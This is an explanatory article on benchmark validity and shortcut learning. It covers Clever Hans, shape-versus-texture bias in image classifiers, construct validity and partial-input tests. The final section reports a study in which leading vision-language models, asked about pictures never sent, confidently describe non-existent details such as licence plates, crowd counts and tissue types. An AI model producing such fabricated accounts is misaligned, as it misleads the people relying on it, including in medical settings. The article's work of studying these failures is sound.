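# Checking whether a model uses the capability a benchmark claims to test

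## What a benchmark score is evidence for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each task is called an item. Usually a program, called an automatic grader, compares the model's answer with a stored one or, if the task is to write software, runs the model's code against a set of tests. The score is usually the share of items the grader marks correct. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets about 25% right. This figure is called the chance accuracy, and readers need to know it to interpret a score.

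People usually care about a benchmark's target capability more than its individual items. For GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, the target capability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Inferring the capability from the score can go wrong for any kind of model. Examples include image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label from a fixed list; vision-language models, which take pictures or video along with text and reply in text; and agents, which work on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser.

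When a benchmark score is misleading, the usual cause is a cue, meaning any feature of the input that helps predict the right answer. Some cues are exactly what the test is about, but others let a model score well without the target capability. A cue or route of the second kind is called a shortcut. More than a century ago, psychologists found that a horse was using one.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to sums, spelled words and named the day of the week for a given date. Simple fraud looked unlikely, because he also answered strangers when his owner was away. In September 1904, a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no sign of deliberate tricks. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a longer investigation in October and November, and his co-worker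 Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst published his account in German in 1907, and the English edition, *Clever Hans* (1911), gives the numbers from the experiments.

To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When the men repeated each problem knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31. When Hans had to read numerals off cards, he was right in 8% of 49 trials in which the questioner did not know the number, and in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner did. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the horse's failures.

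Next he fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 6% of 35 problems correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the difference. He was watching the questioners, who tensed as his taps neared the right number and relaxed when he reached it, and he stopped tapping when they relaxed. Their movements were so slight that they did not know they were making them.

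An earlier set of blinders had been too small. In 39 of those 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had looked round the edge, and the horse got 72% of the 39 right. Von Osten counted such trials as "unseen", so Hans would have seemed to score a little over half without seeing anyone, and the real cue would have looked unnecessary. Pfungst also noticed that Hans was prone to tap three times whatever the question, so a correct "three" was very weak evidence.

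Pfungst removed a suspected cue that Hans should not have needed, kept everything else the same and checked whether Hans still succeeded. Tests of AI models often use a blind test instead, which removes an input that the model should need, such as the picture in a question about a picture. If the model still scores well above chance, other cues were enough to produce that score.

### Shortcuts in neural networks

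Machine-learning researchers now use the horse's name, "Clever Hans", to describe models that rely on unintended features of their training data, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues' *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) grouped such cases under the term "shortcut learning".

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, as a person would; counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller; and classifying by location. The network learned the location rule. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout could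 not reveal this, because all three rules give the same answers there. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons to other positions, accuracy fell to chance.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. It also distinguishes the shortcut opportunity in the data from the rule a given network learns from it. For instance, a set of images can offer texture as a cue, but a classifier trained on them may use either texture or shape.

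### Availability, use and possession

Finding a shortcut in a benchmark raises three separate questions: whether the shortcut is available, whether the model being tested used it, and whether the model has the target capability anyway.

Suppose a reading test has 100 items, each a short story with a question and four possible answers, and in 70 of them the longest answer is the right one. Model A cannot understand the stories and always picks the longest answer. Model B understands the stories imperfectly and ignores length. Model C reads as well as B, but picks the longest answer whenever one answer is clearly longer than the others. The test's makers then write two new versions, one in which all four answers are equally long and one in which the longest answer is always wrong.

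| Model | Original test | Answers equally long | Longest answer always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 25% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 0% |

The original score does not distinguish these models, and neither does the discovery that length predicts the answer, because the shortcut is available to all of them. A and C use it, while B and C can read. Someone who ran only the equal-length version would conclude that C does not use the shortcut, and someone who ran only the other new version would conclude that C cannot read. Real models rarely fit these categories so neatly. One might use length only when the story is hard, so researchers often measure reliance, the degree to which success depends on a cue, by changing or removing the cue and seeing how much the score changes.

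### Construct validity

The reading test lacks what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from testing traits such as personality, which nobody can check directly, and the same is largely true of "reasoning" in a language model.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well published language model benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a small language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining articles and kept 445. For each article, one reviewer filled in a questionnaire on the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the scoring metric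 and the claims its authors made. A second reviewer sorted the answers into simpler categories, and the first reviewer checked the sorting.

Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Some evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing appeared in 53.4%, but the standard for evidence was low, since an argument that the design captured what users want could count.

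The eight recommendations begin with design: benchmark makers should define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and acknowledge the limits of any reused material. They should also check for contamination (test items that have leaked into training data), use statistics, analyse errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. GSM8K does fairly well on these criteria, with one large reservation. Models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues interpret as a likely sign of contamination.

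The review's percentages have three limitations. Two reviewers who independently coded a sample of 46 articles agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. More importantly, it grades what authors wrote about their benchmarks, so it can miss a shortcut that nobody has looked for or mark down a sound test because the paper gives no validity argument. Checking whether a test is sound requires running models on altered items.

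### Performance and competence

A model can fail altered items for reasons unrelated to the target capability. Cognitive scientists address this problem by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies drop their toys without apparent concern for gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. They seem to expect things to fall, and their poor motor control had hidden that expectation. Removing an obstacle does not always reveal a hidden ability, though. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language so that his vocal tract would not limit him, but he never acquired its grammar.

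In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the awkward word "knowledge" for a neural network. Under this definition, a student can perform well without competence by cheating, or have competence but perform badly because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models almost entirely to explain away successes, and hardly ever to explain failures.

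Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human scores on analogy puzzles made from strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting letter positions, which those models did badly without a tool for running code. Either explanation could account for the drop, so it would be sensible to test counting separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend for any extra skill a benchmark requires. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a model unable to reply in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

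Geirhos and colleagues suggest never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. Millière and Rathkopf worry about the opposite mistake, dismissing a method because no human would use it. They contrast a giant table of memorised sums, which fails on any new sum, with an unfamiliar but general algorithm for addition, which they would count as competence. The two positions are compatible if evaluators use the advice about shortcuts to decide what to check first, not to reach a verdict without checking.

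### What it takes to have a capability

All of this assumes some idea of what it means to have a capability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries and is nearly always right. Harding and Sharadin argue that he cannot detect forgeries if he is only sorting battered vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries he sees happen to be the battered ones.

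Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". In their deliberately minimal sense of the word, a model "tries" to add when adding is the best explanation of its output. An evaluator can test for this by editing the input. The answer should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. For example, if a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be correct, but it would still be 57 if 23 were changed to 24. An evaluator should discard such successes before working out how reliable the model is. Harding and Sharadin concede that a behavioural test cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and that for some tasks, such as translation, it is hard to find an edit that makes no difference to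 the task.

Many researchers use a simpler definition, under which a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably, however it does so. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, counts a task as within a model's capability once the probability of solving it passes a threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) requires a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items. There is a decent case for this view. Researchers can observe whether a model succeeds, but often can't observe how. People also rely on rules of thumb at work, and we still consider them able to do their jobs. Even a coding agent that copies an existing fix gives its user working software in that instance.

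A threshold screens out luck but not shortcuts. The location rule for stars and moons worked on every picture with the familiar layout but was useless once the layout changed. Kevin's rule would fail at a sale of well-kept forgeries. People reading a score usually want to know whether success will carry over to new conditions, and that depends on the method behind it.

Harding and Sharadin rightly concede that if Kevin works for an auctioneer who only ever shows him vases he has already memorised, he has the ability that job needs. Likewise, a rule of thumb that gave the right answer for every vase would be a way of detecting forgeries. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how wide a range of conditions a claim covers. The claim "this model solves word problems like these" needs much less evidence than "this model can reason". The required reliability also varies. Harding and Sharadin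 note that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern.

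## Image classifiers: shape or texture

People recognise a cat mainly by its shape, but an image classifier might recognise one by its fur alone and still score well on a test of object recognition. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether classifiers use shape or texture. Four studies reached different conclusions, largely because each used a different test.

Most of the classifiers in the dispute are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over a picture and combine the results across many layers. They are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The common account was that early layers detect edges, later layers join the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise the whole car. Brendel and Bethge cast doubt on this with a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9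 pixels, too small to show an object's outline. It still put the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. A network could therefore use texture as a shortcut on ImageNet, though ordinary CNNs might not have been doing so.

### Setting shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. CNNs recognised these much less often than people did. But CNNs tend to do badly on any picture that looks unlike their training photographs, so this result could not settle whether they relied on shape or texture. The next experiment used pictures whose shape and texture pointed to different answers. In this kind of test, called a cue-conflict test, the experimenter records which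 cue the model follows.

Geirhos and colleagues made the pictures with style transfer, an algorithm that gives one image the texture of another. The algorithm runs a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin through a trained network, then gradually adjusts a new image until the network's responses to it resemble its responses to the cat in spatial layout and its responses to the elephant skin in overall statistics, meaning which features tend to occur together, regardless of where. The result has a cat's outline and an elephant's wrinkled hide. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71% confidence. It labelled the combined picture "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, and no kind of cat was among its top three guesses.

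The full set drew on 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures from 16 everyday categories, including bears, bottles, cars and keyboards. For a bottle "texture", the researchers used a picture packed with bottles. All four CNNs in the study had classified every source image correctly. Geirhos and colleagues made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total, and left the 80 pictures with matching categories out of the analysis. They then calculated the shape bias:

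shape bias = shape choices ÷ (shape choices + texture choices)

A shape choice is an answer that names the category of the outline, and a texture choice names the category of the surface. Shape bias is the number of shape choices divided by the total number of shape and texture choices, which excludes all other answers. If a network makes 30 shape choices and 90 texture choices and gives 80 other answers, its shape bias is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%.

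Ten people who saw each picture for a fraction of a second had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four CNNs chose texture more often than shape. Ten other people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and report texture.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on ordinary ImageNet. The architecture could evidently learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet did little to favor this. The retrained network was also more accurate under most kinds of image distortion, such as noise and changes of contrast.

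The paper contains two caveats that later critics took further. Many of the style-transfer pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise. The CNNs' texture bias was also weaker when the researchers created conflicts between shape and texture in a simpler way, by filling an object's silhouette with another object's texture.

### Taking cues away

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in the experiment. Style transfer copied colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a "chair texture" could contain recognisable parts of a chair. It also spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage in any network that adds up evidence from across the picture. Finally, people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may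 have biased them towards shape.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of backgrounds directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They removed the texture from the background and left the object as it was. Shape-bias scores rose, although the networks had not changed, and they rose by as much as training on stylised pictures raised them in the standard test.

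Burgert and colleagues also object to the test's premise, because a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without needing that cue to recognise ordinary photographs. They therefore used a suppression test, which weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy drops. Pfungst did something similar when he put blinders on Hans.

They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence, and made four altered versions of each:

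- To remove global shape, they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. This breaks up the outline but leaves larger parts, such as a head or a wheel, fairly intact.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, which breaks up the parts too.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

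Shuffling the frames of a video applies the same principle to the order of events. The score, retained accuracy, is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. Twenty people took the same test, each seeing only one version of any photograph. They chose from written category names, which avoided the problem with the icons.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With weakened texture | Without colour |
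|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2 are newer CNNs. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and can relate distant patches to each other from its first layer. CLIP, here also a vision transformer, learned to match 400 million images with their captions.

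Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The standard ResNet50 lost the most accuracy when they scrambled local shape. But it also lost a fifth of its accuracy when they weakened texture, while people lost about 2%. It therefore depended on texture much more than people did.

A modern training recipe raised ResNet50's score without local shape from 28% to 62%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because modern recipes often blank out parts of the training pictures or paste in pieces of others, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles their own alterations. The scoring rule also affected the results. A network's answer counted only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%, whereas people just had to pick a category. When the researchers accepted the network's top category instead, the standard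 ResNet50 rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75%, about level with people.

Shuffling also draws a grid of false edges across the picture. To test the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues laid them over unshuffled photographs. With an 8×8 grid, the edges alone cut the standard ResNet50's score to 54%, and full shuffling cut it to 7%. The false edges don't explain the whole drop but might explain around half of it, though they also interrupt some of the object's real contours. The 28% figure is therefore a rather shaky measure of reliance on local shape.

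The results differed outside everyday photographs. On most of five medical datasets, a ResNet50 lost a lot of accuracy without colour, because colour matters in diagnosing skin and tissue samples. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. On all five satellite datasets, weakening texture reduced accuracy substantially. A field or a housing estate has no characteristic outline, so texture is part of what a satellite classifier ought to learn. The same is true for some ImageNet classes, such as corn and stone walls, which were among the least dependent on local shape.

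### What the shape-bias formula leaves out

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises both the pictures and the scoring of the cue-conflict test. A network that names the shape category in 8% of pictures and the texture category in 2% has a shape bias of 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 80%. A network that names the shape category in 80% of pictures and the texture category in 20% also has a shape bias of 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%, although it always recognises one of the cues and the first network recognises neither in nine pictures out of ten.

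This also means that a network's shape bias can rise because it has become worse at using texture. That probably happened to one ResNet-50 in Kim and colleagues' results, which had undergone heavy adversarial training. This training teaches a network to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool it. The network's shape bias on the 2018 pictures was 74%, against 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but it scored lower on Kim and colleagues' own test of shape recognition, 0.43 against 0.56.

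They also object to the restricted label set. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, but the cue-conflict test counts only the classes that belong to its 16 categories. Suppose a network's top three guesses for a picture are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit is not on the permitted list. The test then records "cat", and if the picture has a cat's outline, the network gets credit for recognising the shape even though its first guess was rabbit. Across the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, restricting the labels raised average accuracy from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture.

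Restricting the labels clearly exaggerates how much these networks recognise, but it may distort the shape-bias ratio less. For ResNet-50, the paper reports a shape bias of 22% with the restricted labels and 18% or 19% (it gives both figures) with all labels.

The pictures were a bigger problem because they often didn't show both cues clearly. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in the 2018 pictures. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. In some pictures one cue was almost invisible, such as a keyboard hidden by elephant skin.

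Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, is made from 6,000 photographs in 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. The shape pictures show an object's contours in white on black, and the texture pictures show rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

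The new score uses the rank of the right answer among all the classes that the network can choose from:

sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the right class)

A correct answer counts as 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if ranked second and 0.01 if ranked hundredth, so a network with those three results would average about 0.50. Kim and colleagues calculate this score separately for shape and texture. They still report a ratio, shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity, but readers can now see both scores as well.

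An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. One trained with a modern recipe scored 0.83 and 0.67, so it used both better. The network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. The low shape score supports the test, because that network could not have recognised an outline.

Still, the balance in ResNet-50 depends on which classes the researchers chose. They measured shape sensitivity on objects like hourglasses and texture sensitivity on objects like strawberries, so a gap between the scores, or the lack of one, might reflect the objects as much as the cues. When Kim and colleagues tried classes without such distinctive features, their ratio no longer detected the effect of training methods meant to promote shape. White contours on black are also very unlike photographs, which is why Geirhos and colleagues had not relied on line drawings.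 Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs recognise their pictures fairly well, but the average accuracy of 46% for shape and 63% for texture probably reduces the problem without removing it.

### Matching the damage

In a suppression test, a network may lose more accuracy from shuffling than from filtering because it relies on shape, or because shuffling does more damage to the picture. Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest that the damage was unequal. At almost the same settings as in their main experiment, the bilateral filter left 52% of the original texture by their measure, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. However, those percentages aren't on a common scale, since one concerns fine detail and the other concerns edges.

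Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to supply a common scale. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) measures how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Describe each of 800 unaltered photographs with a long list of numbers. These come from wavelets, a standard mathematical tool that records how much coarse and fine detail an image has at each position.
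2. Use the category labels to find the combinations of those numbers that best separate the 16 categories. This turns each photograph into a point in a space of at most 15 dimensions, where photographs from the same category tend to cluster.
3. Calculate the separability, J = S_B ÷ S_W. S_B is the scatter between categories: the squared distance from each category's centre to the overall centre, multiplied by the number of pictures in the category and added up. S_W is the scatter within categories, the sum of squared distances from each picture to its own category's centre.
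4. Place the altered pictures in the same space, calculate J again, and compare: SDI = 1 − J(altered) ÷ J(clean).

If the clean photographs have a between-category scatter of 600 and a within-category scatter of 200, J is 3. If blurring changes these to 450 and 300, J falls to 1.5 and the SDI is 0.5. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as in the clean photographs.

Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, each at many strengths. They then compared blurred and warped pictures with similar SDI values. Without this matching, any network would look dependent on shape if scrambling shape destroys more information about the category than smoothing texture does. All five CNNs in the study lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture, contrary to the 2025 conclusion.

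But matching cannot fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur and patch shuffling with a smooth warp that introduces no false edges. Before any matching, at one representative setting of each alteration, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, whereas Burgert and colleagues' standard ResNet50 kept only 28% after the 6×6 shuffle. Applying the index to bilateral filtering and patch shuffling would show how much of the reversal comes from matching.

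Blur also removes texture less selectively than the bilateral filter, which Burgert and colleagues chose partly because Gaussian blur damages shape more. In Jiang and colleagues' checks, one measure of edge preservation fell to 0.57 under blur, where 1 means no change. Some of the accuracy that their CNNs lost under blur may therefore reflect reliance on shape.

It is also unclear whether an index built on handcrafted features compares warping and blur fairly. The features record detail at particular positions, so warping changes them even when the object is still easy to recognise. If the index overstates the damage from warping, a "matched" pair consists of a mild warp and a severe blur, and networks will lose more accuracy under blur whether they rely on shape or texture. The index could also understate the damage from warping, which would have the opposite effect.

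Another weakness is that the same 800 photographs provide both the separating space and the baseline. Jiang and colleagues keep up to 512 dimensions before the final step, a lot for 800 pictures, so the method can separate the categories partly through chance patterns in those photographs. An alteration that disturbs these patterns would raise the SDI without removing anything useful. Jiang and colleagues got broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but these are different ways of measuring distances between groups, and they don't show whether wavelet features were the right starting point.

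A better version would fit the space on a separate set of photographs. It could also set the blur and warping so that each reduces people's accuracy by the same amount, although people too rely on some cues more than others. Jiang and colleagues are right that suppression tests need alterations that do equal damage, and they acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations and features they chose. For now, their result is a good reason to doubt the 2025 ranking of shape above texture, but only weak evidence that texture ranks above shape.

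### Preference and reliance

A model prefers a cue if it follows that cue when another cue points to a different answer. It relies on a cue if its accuracy on ordinary items falls when the cue is removed or weakened. Cue-conflict tests measure preference and suppression tests measure reliance, so the 2018 and 2025 results could both be correct.

When shape and texture are redundant cues, a network can strongly prefer texture and still recognise shapes well. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both the shape and the fur indicate a cat. A network that can use either cue will do well when one is missing, but it must still favour one when they conflict. Similarly, Model C in the reading-test example picked the longest answer whenever one stood out, but could also read the stories. REFINED-BIAS comes closer to testing shape recognition itself because each picture offers only one of the two cues.

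Measuring preference is useful if cues will disagree in use, as with a toy cat made of an unusual material, and measuring reliance is useful if a cue will often be missing, as when fog hides fine detail. Attribution maps try to show which part of the picture influenced the answer, which neither measure does.

The statement "CNNs are biased towards texture" is too broad. CNNs with standard ImageNet training usually classify style-transfer pictures by texture, but those pictures favour texture. How much they rely on texture in ordinary photographs is still unsettled, because researchers have no agreed way to remove equal amounts of shape and texture.

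### Vision-language models

Training on images and text together seems to shift models towards shape. CLIP had the most human-like results in Burgert and colleagues' suppression test, and Kim and colleagues found a consistent preference for shape in three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift in image encoders trained with help from language, but its evidence comes from a cue-conflict test of the kind Kim and colleagues criticise.

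Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, give a much less favourable picture of vision-language models. They showed 26 models full-colour images and then white silhouettes of the same objects on black. On 100 ImageNet classes, the average accuracy of 16 open-weight models fell from 41% to 6%. On 1,160 Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 fell from 79% to 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78% to 23%. Baranwal and colleagues call this drop a "Texture Bias Cliff" and describe it as universal.

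Baranwal and colleagues' own results don't support the word "universal". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 27% and 28% on the Pokémon with or without colour, and the open-weight models' average on a dataset of thin objects fell only from 47.5% to 46.5%. Silhouettes also remove colour, background and every contour inside the outline, not just texture. Baranwal and colleagues shrank the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels on the longer side, and they acknowledge that low resolution may explain some of the errors. So the test shows that many models from 2025 and earlier were poor at naming silhouettes, but not that they relied on texture in particular.

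In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) note earlier findings that vision-language models have a higher shape bias than their image encoders, and that prompts can shift it only within limits. They tested current open-weight models and people on seven other cue conflicts. The one most similar to shape against texture combined the coarse, blurry layout of one object with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse layout 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61% of the time. This conflict only loosely matches shape against texture, because sharp outlines are also fine detail.

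Another test of conflicting cues placed a written word over a picture of a different object. Under a neutral prompt, the four models that the researchers studied in most detail answered with the word between 7% and 43% of the time. When the prompt asked for the text, all four did so more than 98% of the time. The models could therefore read the word, even though they favored the object under the neutral prompt.

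Prompts worked far less well for coarse layout and fine detail. InternVL3.5-8B followed fine detail 40% of the time under a neutral prompt and only 48% with a prompt that asked for it. To find out why, Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify each cue from the models' internal activity. The classifiers identified objects and words with 96% to 99% accuracy, but never exceeded 72% for coarse layout or fine detail in any model. The language part of the model may not have received this information in a form it could use.

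The researchers then added a few trained inputs to the model's image encoder, without changing the model's weights. With these inputs, InternVL3.5-8B followed fine detail 98.7% of the time. A model can therefore ignore a cue under every prompt an evaluator tries and still be able to use it after a little training.

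## Image questions answered without the image

A benchmark question about a picture can sometimes be answered from its wording alone. For example, most people could guess the height of a dishwasher without seeing it. To find out how much of a model's score can come from wording, researchers remove the pictures and compare the model's accuracy with chance and with its normal score. This blind test is also called a partial-input test because researchers can instead remove other parts of an item, such as the question in a biology benchmark.

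### Half of a sentence pair

Much of what researchers know about blind tests comes from work on language between 2018 and 2023. The models studied are now obsolete, but the arguments still apply.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It labelled 67% of the test sentences correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%.

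The workers often contradicted a caption by using "nobody" or "sleeping", or by writing about a cat, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. They often wrote true sentences by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "animal" and "outdoors". Their sentences that were only possibly true tended to be longer.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into easy items, which their classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93% on the easy items and 73% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models relied heavily on the workers' habits. That is plausible, but the hard items may also have been more difficult for other reasons.

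Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. A model that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. They pointed out that such a model can succeed by learning statistical quirks of the dataset or by knowing about the world, though only the second is arguably part of understanding language.

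Neither result showed what a model does when it has both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose 600 items that a blind model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, then rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. In one item, the sentence to label described a girl riding her ox in a desert. It was false given the original caption, which placed her in a green field, and true given the edited caption, which placed her in the Sahara. A model that had learned to label the sentence "false" from its wording alone would get the edited item wrong.

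A model trained on full SNLI pairs averaged 73% accuracy on the edited SNLI items, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. It was clearly using the captions, though the drop suggests that it sometimes relied on the hypothesis's wording instead. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 90% depending on the type of edit. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a high blind score is a warning that a model might be ignoring part of the input, but not proof that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the work to more tasks and found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

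A low blind score can mislead too. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a blind SNLI model one extra word, the last noun of the caption, which let it solve 15% of the items it had got wrong. For example, it learned that "The young boy is crying" is false if the caption ends in "camera", since children in photo captions usually smile at cameras. This shortcut uses words from both sentences, so a test that hides either sentence can't detect it.

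So a blind test can show that a shortcut is available, but not that a model uses it or lacks the target capability.

### Describing pictures that nobody sent

The blind test in the 2018 studies required training a separate classifier. With a modern vision-language model, researchers can leave out the picture and ask the same question. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues did this in *Mirage* (2026) with leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

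The researchers first wrote 200 questions that each referred to a picture, such as an X-ray, a licence plate or a crowd, and sent them to models without the picture. Another model judged whether each reply mentioned the missing picture or expressed any doubt. Each model confidently described non-existent visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

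Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour a mirage. How often it occurred depended on the prompt. When they added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat interfaces, at least until the prompt mentioned an attachment.

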